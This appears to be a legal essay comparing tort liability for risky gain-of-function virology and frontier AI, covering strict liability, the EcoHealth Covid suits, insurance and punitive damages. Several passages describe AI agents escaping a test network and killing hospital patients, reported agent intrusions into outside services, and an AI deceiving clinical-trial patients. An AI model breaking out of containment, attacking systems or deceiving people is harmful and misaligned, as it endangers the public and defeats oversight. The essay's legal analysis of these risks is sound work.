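Shavell would abolish the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because an activity does not become safer when more people take it up, and the total harm grows. In his view, the advisers who worked on the 1938 Restatement invented the requirement, and he argues that no other country uses it to limit strict liability. England may be closer to the American position than he allows, since Lord Bingham wrote in *Transco* that the defendant's use of land must be "extraordinary and unusual".

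Location matters little in either field. A remote site would protect neighbours from an explosion, but an infected worker can board a plane, and an AI agent can reach a hospital's network from any data centre.

The activity's value to the community could matter a great deal in states that still use the six factors. A virologist would cite surveillance and vaccines, and an AI developer would cite uses such as medicine and education. *Just Strict Liability* criticises this kind of reasoning, arguing that judges who treat strict liability as a policy tool can give activities they favour a hidden subsidy by labelling them ordinarily dangerous. The Third Restatement's test avoids this problem by leaving out the activity's value, which makes it better for plaintiffs in both fields.

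Both versions cover only physical harm. The 40 deaths in the laboratory case and the three in the hospital count, but the wages millions lose in a lockdown do not. The hospital's bill in the harmless variant faces the same obstacle as in negligence. Most of the harm AI agents have done so far, such as stealing data, would also not be covered.

### The argument for including frontier AI

Three law professors have made the best-known arguments for treating at least some AI as abnormally dangerous: Gabriel Weil, Renee Henson and Keith Porcaro. They differ in detail, but the argument has four premises:

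1. Serious risk remains even when an AI developer takes reasonable care.
2. Negligence law leaves the cost of that remaining risk with the victims.
3. Tort law already has a rule for activities of this kind.
4. Frontier AI meets the conditions of that rule, or the conditions should change so that it does.

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that even best practice may leave too much risk, because AI safety is an unsolved technical problem. A developer could install the best available safeguards and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. Porcaro (2026) makes a narrower claim in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. He argues that some danger to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do, because models are getting better at breaking into systems and their guardrails will always be imperfect. His main example, OpenAI's intrusion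 into Hugging Face, does not support this very well, because it sounds more like a lack of care than a risk that care could not remove. By his account, the company tested an advanced model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible.

Weil begins his case for the second premise with the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, he argues, a court would examine a developer's tests and safeguards but not its decision to build and release a system that nobody fully understands. A company that had done all the standard testing would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to work.

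Weil compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers, which are already subject to strict liability. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, prefers a comparison to nuclear energy, whose creators also acknowledged that it could do enormous harm they did not fully understand. Porcaro argues that strict liability has a practical advantage because judges and juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full amount from either.

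The fourth premise is the weakest, as all three authors partly concede. Weil thinks the cost of computing power makes frontier training plainly uncommon, and that the evidence supports a highly significant remaining risk. But he accepts that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a substantial legal innovation, and that courts applying existing doctrine mechanically would probably not do it. He wants courts to extend the doctrine if they become convinced of the danger, or legislatures to do so. Porcaro admits that his proposal is no "slam-dunk", because the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage rather than stolen data. He expects courts to extend it most readily where a cyberattack causes physical harm, as in the test-network case.

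Henson applies the six-factor test for abnormally dangerous activities to a widely used tool that selects patients for extra medical care and that favoured White patients over Black ones. She concludes that the tool may qualify, but she would drop the factors about common usage and location because they fit AI poorly. She does not claim that every AI injury should lead to strict liability.

She prefers strict liability partly because AI's unpredictability makes its harms almost impossible to foresee. This argument could hurt a plaintiff in states that follow the Third Restatement, which requires the risk to be foreseeable. A plaintiff there would do better to argue that the general danger is foreseeable even if the details are not. The developer in the test-network case could have foreseen that an agent with lowered safeguards might attack other computers, even if it could not have guessed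 which ones.

### How much of a dangerous activity to carry on

Shavell's main argument for strict liability is that it influences how often people do something dangerous, as well as how carefully they do it. Courts rarely find someone negligent for driving too many miles or running too many experiments. Someone who is careful each time can therefore ignore the harm that the activity as a whole does to others.

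Suppose a laboratory can run up to five experiments a year and takes all reasonable care with each. It runs the most valuable ones first. Each experiment causes an average of $300,000 in harm to outsiders, mostly from a very small chance of a very large accident.

| Experiment | Value to the laboratory | Expected harm to others | Net effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | +$700,000 |
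| Second | $600,000 | $300,000 | +$300,000 |
| Third | $400,000 | $300,000 | +$100,000 |
| Fourth | $200,000 | $300,000 | −$100,000 |
| Fifth | $100,000 | $300,000 | −$200,000 |

Under negligence, the laboratory pays for none of this harm, so it runs all five experiments, for a combined net benefit of $800,000. If it is strictly liable, it expects to pay $300,000 per experiment, so it stops after the third, and the net benefit rises to $1.1 million. A judge doesn't have to work out the right number of experiments, because the laboratory has a reason to do so itself.

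A second advantage of strict liability, according to Shavell, is that it discourages carelessness that is hard to prove, such as texting at the wheel. A driver who will have to pay for any accident has a reason to put the phone away even if nobody could prove it was in use. Similarly, a court can find out whether a developer ran a safety test, but it may struggle to establish how hard the staff looked for problems.

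All this assumes the defendant could pay. A laboratory or company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of liability stops growing once the damages exceed that amount. This is one reason Weil would add punitive damages in some cases.

### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan thinks that strict liability would make AI developers pay for far too much harm caused by other people. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and empties a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a university carelessly adapts a sound model to diagnose rare diseases, and it misdiagnoses a patient. Under a general rule of strict liability, the original developer would have to pay in both cases, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept that.

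Weil and Henson do not want a rule that broad. Strict liability could be confined to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, with programming lessons left to negligence. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to those who use them. He also doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own may be abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear how to classify one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. These models differ in how much risk they create and what justifies it, and negligence law already considers both.

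These are good objections to strict liability for released models, but they have little force in either hypothetical case, where no customer or criminal comes between the defendant and the victims. The AI developer was itself running the agent, and the virologists were doing their own experiment.

Ramakrishnan's point about benefits that developers do not capture also changes the laboratory example. Suppose that each experiment gives the public knowledge worth $250,000, for which the laboratory receives nothing. The fourth and fifth experiments are now worth doing, but under strict liability the laboratory still stops after three, so negligence gives the better result. Ramakrishnan suggests that fear of liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market in this way.

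Shavell and Weil reply that the government should subsidise the benefits and keep strict liability for the harm. A grant of $250,000 per experiment would persuade the laboratory to run all five. Ramakrishnan thinks this could not work for general-purpose AI. A developer with a large grant would still have a reason to stop its model from writing code that a few users might misuse, because it would keep the grant either way. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to design such a subsidy. His reply is persuasive for chatbots, but a grant for a named virology experiment is much easier to design, since public agencies already fund research project by project.

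Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's claim that negligence law cannot apply to the decision to go ahead. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where they cannot do so without substantial risk. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, releasing a model that nobody can make safe may itself be negligent. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could predict or prevent its model's dangerous behaviour. He thinks a developer who argued this would risk punitive damages.

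He is probably right about a single reckless release. But Shavell's argument is also about how much of an activity people do, which negligence law is less able to limit. A jury might decide that a developer should never have released a certain model, or that a laboratory should not have attempted a certain experiment, but it is unlikely to decide that the laboratory's first three experiments were reasonable and its fourth was one too many.

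The last objection concerns doubt about causation. A plaintiff who suspects that a hacker used a particular model may have only weak evidence of it. In *Zuchowicz*, clear carelessness helped make up for weak evidence of causation. In another case Ramakrishnan cites, a ship's captain refused to turn back for a crew member who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but an appeals court awarded full damages. Because strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, judges might have less reason to be lenient about causation and might dismiss more cases for lack of it. Ramakrishnan admits that this is speculative. Plaintiffs could still offer evidence of carelessness, and many would, in the hope of winning punitive damages.

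### Doubts within the AI safety community

Some people who work on AI safety and want developers to be accountable think the comparisons with dynamite and nuclear power are faulty. They argue that supporters of strict liability pick out features AI shares with these things without explaining why those are the features that matter. None of the usual examples acts autonomously, for instance. They also argue that courts imposed strict liability for explosives and tigers after these had already hurt people and experts and the public agreed they were dangerous, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe and there is no such agreement about the risk that it will. These critics add that the benefits of AI go well beyond the companies that build it, whereas a blaster risks other people's safety mainly for private gain.

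The point about autonomy is weaker than it looks, since a tiger also acts on its own and the law holds its owner strictly liable largely for that reason. Disagreement about the danger is a more serious problem for plaintiffs, in virology as well as AI. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories, but experts still disagree sharply over the risk from enhanced influenza. For AI, the criticism is partly out of date. By late July 2026, according to Porcaro, OpenAI's agents had breached at least four outside services. A judge would therefore have a real example of an agent escaping from a test, although an escape that kills thousands of people is still hypothetical.

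These critics would keep liability based on fault but reverse the burden of proof, so the developer would have to prove it had been careful. This is close to the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. The families in the test-network case would probably win under this rule, because a developer that lowered an agent's safeguards without checking the network could hardly prove it had taken reasonable care. The rule would not help the victims of a developer that had made every reasonable check and still lost control of its agent.

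## Lawsuits over viruses that escaped, or may have escaped, from laboratories

No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether a laboratory that makes a virus more dangerous is strictly liable if the virus escapes. The closest decisions concern a cattle disease in England and Covid-19 in the United States. The claimants lost, but mostly for reasons that would not protect the team in the laboratory case.

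### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright

Four decades before the 2007 leak at Pirbright, a firm of auctioneers sued the institute there in a leading case, *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966). Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but governments fight it by slaughtering herds and closing livestock markets, so an outbreak costs money far beyond the infected farms. The auctioneers had lost income when the authorities closed the markets at Guildford and Farnham. The judge, Widgery, assumed for the sake of argument that the virus had escaped through the institute's carelessness, and considered whether the auctioneers could then recover that income.

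The judge held that the auctioneers could not recover damages. The institute owed a duty of care to people who owned cattle nearby, because it could foresee that an escaped virus would infect their animals. It owed no such duty to the auctioneers, who owned nothing that the virus could damage. Their claim under *Rylands v Fletcher* also failed, because they had no interest in any land the virus might have reached.

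Lawyers call the auctioneers' loss pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Widgery pointed out that an outbreak hurts almost every business in a farming district, including hauliers, dairies and sellers of cattle feed. If the auctioneers could sue, it is hard to see why the others could not. A rule based on physical damage at least limits the number of claimants, because only so many people own cattle near a laboratory.

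In *D Pride and Partners v Institute for Animal Health* (2009), livestock farmers sued over the 2007 leak. Their animals had never caught the disease, but they had lost money because the government restricted the movement and export of livestock. They had a better argument than the auctioneers in *Weller* because they owned the kind of property that the virus threatened. They also argued that some animals had suffered physically, because they lost condition or grew past their best weight while stuck on the farm. The judge, Tugendhat, nevertheless followed *Weller* and ended these claims without a trial.

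The owners of infected animals could therefore sue if they could prove fault, but they had less need to, because the British government pays compensation for animals it slaughters. The farmers with healthy herds received no such compensation and had no claim in tort.

American courts usually exclude pure economic loss too. New York's highest court did so in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v Finlandia Center* (2001), in which shops had lost trade after a building's partial collapse closed the surrounding streets. New Jersey allows more of these claims. In 1985 its highest court let an airline sue over business it lost when a chemical leak from a railway tank car forced it out of its terminal, because the defendants could have foreseen harm to that particular business. Even in New Jersey, a restaurant that closed during a pandemic would struggle to show that its losses were more foreseeable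 than any other restaurant's. This obstacle does not apply to the families of the 40 people who die in the laboratory case, because death is physical harm.

### The suits against EcoHealth Alliance

EcoHealth Alliance used grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study bat coronaviruses, and passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Several groups of Americans who had caught Covid-19, or whose relatives had died of it, sued EcoHealth in New York. They alleged that the Wuhan institute had created the virus and let it escape.

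Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, and none of these courts decided the question. EcoHealth asked the judges to dismiss the suits at the outset. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy.

The plaintiffs in *McKinniss* made thirteen claims, including negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, failure to warn, and assault and battery. They sued EcoHealth and several scientists, including EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, and Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina. Justice Eisenpress of the New York Supreme Court, Rockland County, which is a trial court, dismissed every claim in September 2023 and refused to reconsider in February 2024 (*Matter of McKinniss v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*, 2024).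 She found that the defendants owed the plaintiffs no duty because the two sides had never dealt with each other directly. If the plaintiffs could sue, she reasoned, so could more than 770 million other people, and the fear of such suits would discourage research that might prevent the next pandemic.

Another trial judge reached the same result in December 2023, in *Vega v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (New York Supreme Court, Nassau County). Justice McCormack wrote that EcoHealth had the same connection to the plaintiffs as to "every other person on Earth". He thought the biggest flaw in their case was that they were trying to blame EcoHealth for the Wuhan institute's alleged carelessness. The plaintiffs had a statement from a former employee who said he had warned Daszak about safety at some foreign laboratories, but McCormack treated it as one man's opinion, given for a different case.

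Susan Heath sued EcoHealth Alliance in federal court for negligence and strict liability after her husband, Henry Hurst, died of Covid-19 in October 2021. Judge Rochon dismissed the suit in December 2024, and three Second Circuit judges upheld the dismissal on 17 September 2025 in *Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance*. They explained that under New York law, a defendant may owe a duty to prevent harm by someone else if it has actual control over that person. Heath's own complaint ruled this out, because she had alleged, presumably as a criticism, that EcoHealth "had no supervision nor control" over the Wuhan institute.

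Her strict liability claim failed partly because the only activity she had plausibly alleged was funding coronavirus research in general. She had not alleged that EcoHealth's money went to gain-of-function experiments. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her case, No. 25-740, on 23 February 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). Such a refusal does not mean that the justices agreed with the lower court's decision.

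Jenny Golden and her fellow plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had specifically funded gain-of-function work, according to the appeal ruling in FindLaw's *Golden v. EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*. Their claims included negligence, strict liability, public nuisance, infliction of emotional distress, conspiracy and wrongful death. The First Department of New York's Appellate Division, the state's middle level of court, rejected them all on 30 September 2025. The judges held that negligence requires more than a duty to society in general, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that the defendants owed them a specific duty. On strict liability, the judges considered whether the defendants' conduct, rather than the virus, was abnormally dangerous. Since the defendants had not controlled the laboratory or its methods, the judges did not see how "mere funding" created a high risk that reasonable care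 could not remove.

In May 2026, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, refused to hear *Jenny Golden, etc. v EcoHealth Alliance Inc* (2026). *Golden* is probably the most important of these rulings for future cases, because trial judges throughout New York normally have to follow it unless the appeals court for their own part of the state disagrees. *Heath* is a summary order, which does not set a precedent.

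A better complaint might have come closer to success by arguing that EcoHealth had some control over the Wuhan laboratory, because it had a duty to monitor the work and the power to cut off the laboratory's money. Even so, that is much less control than running the experiments. In January 2025 the US health department barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years, partly because EcoHealth had not properly monitored the work in Wuhan.

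### What the judges wrote about research in general

Most of the judges could have stopped after finding that EcoHealth only paid for the work. Several also made broad statements about the safety and value of research, which a laboratory's lawyers could quote even if the laboratory had done the experiments itself.

Eisenpress went furthest, writing that "laboratory accidents are rare", that scientific research does not carry a high risk of injury, and that reasonable care can remove its risks. She added that coronavirus research is extremely valuable and that no risks outweigh its value. McCormack called the search for vaccines a vital function that is worth the risks. The Second Circuit also relied, more briefly, on the "common usage and value to the community" of biomedical research.

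These statements rest on little evidence. The judges had heard from no experts, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's dispute with Fouchier shows how much experts can disagree about the danger. The Second Circuit also treated all biomedical research as one activity, although very little of it involves making viruses more transmissible.

McCormack and Rochon both took NIH's support for EcoHealth as a sign that the research was worthwhile. Since July 2026, however, the US government has refused to fund dangerous gain-of-function research, so plaintiffs in a future case could cite federal policy in their favor.

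The Second Circuit also reasoned that Heath had implicitly admitted that care could reduce the risk, because she accused EcoHealth of careless oversight. That reasoning would count against almost every plaintiff, since anyone hurt by a dangerous activity is likely to claim both negligence and strict liability. Federal procedure expressly lets plaintiffs make inconsistent claims in the alternative. The two claims also need not conflict, because better containment might prevent many escapes and still leave a serious risk.

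Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a US non-profit, feared that later judges would read *McKinniss* to mean that strict liability can never apply to scientific research, however dangerous. Such a reading would matter most for privately funded work, which largely falls outside federal oversight. The group prepared a friend-of-the-court brief (a submission from a non-party) with Marc Lipsitch, the molecular biologist Alina Chan and the biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos.

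The brief argued that research on potential pandemic pathogens can cause a catastrophe, that laboratory accidents are more common than people think, and that the dangers of some experiments almost certainly outweigh their benefits. The group did not ask the appeals court to let the plaintiffs win, but wanted it to leave room for later judges to consider the particular experiment before them. The group takes no formal position on the origin of Covid-19, though it considers a leak from the Wuhan institute a credible theory.

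In March 2025, four judges of the New York Appellate Division, Second Department, denied permission to file the brief in *McKinniss v Ecohealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) and gave no reasons. They do not appear to have decided the appeal itself. The group also took part in Heath's appeal, as did Lipsitch and Lentzos, but the Second Circuit's order does not discuss their arguments. *Golden* did more to ease the group's fear, because the First Department based its strict liability decision on EcoHealth's lack of control and left out the praise for research.

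The group itself holds that research on these pathogens at an inappropriate biosafety level should count as abnormally dangerous. This describes the laboratory case exactly, but it fits awkwardly with the doctrine of strict liability. If the work is dangerous because the biosafety level was wrong, a defence lawyer will say that reasonable care would have removed the danger and that the case belongs under negligence. The families would do better to argue that the experiment is abnormally dangerous at any biosafety level, and that the team's choice of level increased the danger.

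### Governments and their contractors

The Wuhan institute would have been the more obvious defendant, but it belongs to the Chinese state. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states and their agencies from most suits in American courts. It has an exception for injuries in the United States, but judges generally require the careless act to have happened there too, so a leak in another country would not qualify.

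In March 2025, Missouri won a judgment of about $24 billion against China for hoarding protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. The court did not find that the virus leaked from a laboratory. Missouri had sued in 2020 over the start of the pandemic, an alleged cover-up and the hoarding. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that sovereign immunity barred everything except the hoarding claim, which could proceed because it concerned commercial activity with a direct effect in the United States. China did not defend itself, so Missouri won by default, though the judge still required evidence that China had cornered the market in masks and other equipment. Most of the state's loss was tax revenue, and the judge tripled the total under antitrust law. Missouri still has to find Chinese property that it can lawfully seize.

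The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for the negligence of its employees, but not for harm that arises in a foreign country. The Act also does not make the government strictly liable for dangerous activities. In *Laird v Nelms* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that, without proof of fault, a couple could not sue over damage to their property from the sonic booms of military aircraft.

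The broadest exception covers discretionary decisions, meaning choices that involve judgement about policy. In *Berkovitz v United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine that federal officials had approved. The family alleged that officials had skipped steps the rules required, and the Supreme Court let them sue on that claim because an official has no discretion to break a mandatory rule. If the virologists in the laboratory case were federal employees, the government would argue that their choice of biosafety level was discretionary, since institutions normally set their own level. The families would look for a rule that required staff to follow their own risk assessment.

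A federal grant does not make a scientist a federal employee, so scientists at private institutions can be sued in the ordinary way. However, many leading US virology laboratories are at public universities, and states have immunities of their own. One of the two H5N1 projects that started the gain-of-function debate took place at the University of Wisconsin. Under Wisconsin law, a plaintiff can recover at most $250,000 for a state employee's negligence, a small fraction of what a jury might award for a death.

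Private contractors can share some of the government's immunity. Under *Yearsley v W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), a contractor is not liable for work that the government validly authorised and instructed it to do. It loses this protection if it violates those instructions, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Campbell-Ewald v Gomez* (2016). An AI developer that tested an agent for a defence agency could invoke the rule if the agency had ordered it to lower the safeguards. This defence would be harder to make if the agency had also ordered a sealed network and the developer had left a connection open.

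### Defendants that control the danger themselves

The virologists in the laboratory case made the strain and chose the biosafety level, so they cannot argue, as EcoHealth did, that someone else ran the experiment. Rochon discussed a useful precedent for the families, *Baker v Saint-Gobain* (2017), in which a federal court in New York held that manufacturers owed a duty not to pollute their neighbours' drinking water. She distinguished it from Heath's case because those manufacturers had controlled how they disposed of the chemical. By that reasoning, the virologists look much more like the manufacturers than like EcoHealth.

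The judges' fear of unlimited claims would be harder to overcome, because it does not depend on who ran the laboratory. The families can answer that there are only 40 victims and that sequencing links each one to the strain. If the outbreak had killed 40 million, the same judges might have worried that a duty to so many people would have no limit. The law would then give a laboratory more protection the more people it killed, which is hard to defend.

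In 1866 New York's highest court dealt with a similar problem crudely, holding that a railroad whose carelessness had started a fire was not liable for a house that burned when the fire spread. Alexander (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, links the trial ruling in *Heath* to *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928) and quotes Judge Andrews's dissent, which discusses the fire rule. Andrews admitted that the railroad in the fire case had plainly caused the damage and that the court had limited liability for reasons of public policy. The virologists' lawyers might ask a judge to end liability after the first infected person outside the laboratory. A judge should be reluctant to do so, because infection from person to person is the danger that containment exists to prevent.

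Public nuisance would help the families less. This tort covers interference with rights that the whole public shares, such as the right to safe streets, and a private person can sue only over an injury different in kind from everyone else's. The judges in *Golden* accepted that physical injury normally meets this test, but said it does not when the nuisance is a new virus, because everyone who catches it suffers the same kind of harm.

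In the test-network case, the patients who died were all in one hospital, so a New York judge would have little reason to fear unlimited claims. The developer also ran its own test, while EcoHealth's position is closer to that of an investor who funds an AI developer but has no say in its tests.

Liability for released models is harder to determine. Both courts in *Heath* relied on *Hamilton v Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot by criminals, partly because they were not in the best position to prevent the shootings. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor its users and cut them off, so a court could distinguish it from a gun manufacturer. A developer that lets anyone download the model chooses to give up that control, but *Hamilton* might still protect it.

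## Harm too large to pay for: insurance and punitive damages

A court can order a defendant to pay any sum, but victims cannot collect more than the defendant and its insurers have. In the two invented cases, the defendants might have enough. At $10 million a life, the three hospital deaths come to $30 million, which a frontier AI developer could easily pay. The 40 influenza deaths come to $400 million, which a rich university might barely be able to pay. A pandemic that killed 17 million people would come to $170 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

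### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a company worth $1 billion does something that could cause $100 billion of harm. If the disaster happens, the company loses everything and the victims bear the other $99 billion, so the company bears at most one hundredth of the cost. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Shavell analyzed the economics in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a company with $1 billion to lose could cause a disaster that does $100 billion of harm. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company expects to lose only $1 million. A precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves the chance would save other people almost $50 million a year. It would save the company only $500,000, so a company that cares only about money would not buy it. A measure that halved the size of the disaster would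 save the company nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. Weil similarly argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that if an AI system kills a million people and bankrupts the company, further deaths cost the company nothing.

Strict liability does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose the precaution costs only $800,000 a year and a court would treat it as reasonable care. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution avoids all liability, which saves it $1 million a year, so the precaution is worth buying. Under strict liability, the company would still have to pay after an accident. The precaution would then save it only $500,000 a year, so the company would not buy it.

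Bankruptcy also costs the owners the company's future profits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that accounts for this loss. A company may take even more care than it should if an accident is the main threat to its survival. If the main threat is poor profits, it takes less care than the simple model predicts, because every dollar it spends on safety brings bankruptcy closer. A developer that is losing money to keep up with its rivals may well be in that position.

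Many universities pay for accidents out of their own funds instead of buying insurance, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that these funds would not cover a catastrophe. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, an earlier working paper by the same three researchers (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), suggests that a university's financial planners may never consider the liability risks of particular experiments.

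In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil applies the term "practically non-compensable" to harm that is too large to insure, and also to human extinction and the collapse of the legal system, which would leave nobody to sue or no court to hear the claim. As he understands it, insurance policies now have a maximum of around $10 billion, or about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each.

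### Compulsory insurance or a state charge for virology

Farquhar and colleagues propose two ways to make laboratories pay in advance for the risk of gain-of-function research. In the first, a statute makes a laboratory strictly liable for accidents and requires it to insure against them, so the premium becomes part of the project's cost. In the second, a public body estimates the expected harm, assigns a monetary value to deaths, and charges the laboratory the total before the work begins.

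Either way, a funder compares the project's scientific promise with its full cost, as it would if the project needed an expensive microscope. Nobody has to put a figure on the benefits, which the three researchers consider much harder to estimate than the risks. They would raise research budgets to cover the new expense, so that the scheme moves money towards safer work without reducing research overall. They would also consider forbidding insurers to raise a laboratory's premium after it reports an accident, since laboratories might otherwise not report accidents.

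An insurer has its own money at stake and so has a reason to estimate the risk accurately, whereas politicians might pressure a public assessor. But an insurer pays only when someone is liable. If a terrorist makes a virus from a published paper, it may be impossible to hold the laboratory liable, and only the state charge would cover that risk. Because of the federal funding ban, the proposal now matters in the United States mainly for private laboratories, which a compulsory insurance law could also cover.

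The estimates of pandemic risk from Lipsitch and Inglesby and from Fouchier give some idea of the premium. The table shows the average yearly payout for one laboratory at $10 million a death, before the insurer adds its costs and profit. The last column assumes the law caps liability at $10 billion.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of a pandemic | Premium for all the harm | Premium with a $10 billion cap |
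|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low end | 0.01% | $20 billion | $1 million |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high end | 0.1% | $14 trillion | $10 million |
| Fouchier, with 1.4 billion deaths | under 1 in 33 billion | under $420,000 | under $1 |

Farquhar and colleagues accept a cap on cover because no laboratory could pay $20 billion a year and no insurer could honour the policy. The cap makes the premium affordable by excluding nearly all the harm. A capped premium could still give laboratories a reason to install safer containment. If containment costs $5 million a year and removes most of the risk, installing it would save money for a laboratory with a $10 million premium, but not for one with a $1 million premium. A state charge needs no insurer and so no cap, but at $20 billion a year it would amount to a ban.

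Insurers have said little in public about covering this research. Farquhar and colleagues reported some interest but no working market. The possible losses are too large for even the biggest reinsurers, which insure insurers. With so few customers, modelling the risk might also cost more than the business would earn. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that private-sector representatives at a June 2018 meeting in London worried about the lack of international standards for assessing such experiments. NTI concluded that insurers were unlikely to set safety conditions without agreed standards, but might accept technical standards written by biotechnology experts.

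The idea began with a 2014 online post, where one reader raised the further doubt that an insurer that expects to collapse in the disaster has little more reason than the laboratory to price the risk properly. Cotton-Barratt (2014) replied in *Effective policy?* that insurers were more likely to charge unreasonably high prices, and that they already cover terrorism, which is arguably harder to model.

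### Punitive damages after a smaller accident

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to collect the money through the courts. A developer whose model could cause a catastrophe may first cause a smaller, similar accident that leaves victims alive to sue and a court able to hear them. Weil would let the jury in that case add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened.

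Suppose a practice has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that would do *H* in damage and could not be compensated, and a probability *q* of causing a smaller accident for which a court can award damages. The developer's expected payment for the catastrophe should be *pH*. Since a court can make the developer pay only when the smaller accident happens, the extra award has to be *pH/q*.

If each test of the kind in the test-network case has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, and each life is valued at $10 million, then *H* is $10 trillion and *pH* is $10 million. If each test also has a 1-in-500 chance of an accident like the one at the hospital, the extra award is $5 billion. A developer that ran 500 such tests would expect one hospital accident and one $5 billion award, or $10 million a test.

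Weil's own formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also covers cases with many plaintiffs and several kinds of accident. Each plaintiff receives damages for a share of the expected uncompensable harm, proportional to their share of the expected compensable harm. Weil then adjusts the award for how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the uncompensable risk. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks patients into taking part. Measures that would have prevented this deception might also stop a more capable system from deceiving everyone, so the award should be high. It should be low if the developer could have prevented the injury without reducing the larger risk.

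For the incentive to work, juries have to divide by the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected beforehand. Weil suggests that they could measure this total by the harm the system has actually done. In the example, the developer would then pay only $10 million, and only after the one test in 500 that goes wrong. That averages $20,000 a test, far below the $10 million the formula is meant to charge.

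The method also works only up to the amount the developer can pay. Weil's example is a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. The expected loss is $80 billion, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. If the chance of a smaller accident is 1 in 500, the award would have to be 500 times that, or $40 trillion, and the developer would again be judgment-proof. Punitive damages can therefore make developers pay in advance for the risk of a large disaster, but not for the risk of the worst ones unless smaller accidents are common.

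Weil accepts that his scheme would work badly if developers expected few warning accidents. In the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he acknowledges that developers might work hard to prevent small, embarrassing accidents while doing little to prevent a catastrophe. He proposes his adjustment for this reason, but it requires a jury to judge how far a precaution against one event would have reduced the chance of another that has never happened.

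The scheme suits virology even less. The most likely small accident in that field is an infected worker, and Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infected worker sets off uncontrolled spread at 5% or more. Even if the pandemic killed only 17 million people, the extra award for a single infection would be about $8.5 trillion. Using Fouchier's much lower estimate of the chance of onward spread, the award would still be hundreds of billions of dollars for the deadliest pandemic in the range. There might not even be a trial, because an American worker who gets sick on the job normally receives workers' compensation and cannot sue the employer.

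### Limits on punitive awards

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages that Utah's courts had awarded a couple, on top of $1 million in compensation, because their car insurer had refused in bad faith to settle claims against them. The Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy due process, and that where the compensation is substantial, the limit may be an equal sum.

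The $5 billion award in the example is 167 times the $30 million in compensation. If the award were capped at nine times the compensation, the families could receive $270 million, about a twentieth of what the formula requires. If it were capped at the same amount as the compensation, they could receive $30 million.

Weil knows of no precedent for calculating punitive damages from a disaster that did not happen. The closest case is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 in compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and that juries may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people who are not part of the case. The award Weil proposes is almost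 entirely for harm to other people, so this ruling may be a greater obstacle than the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

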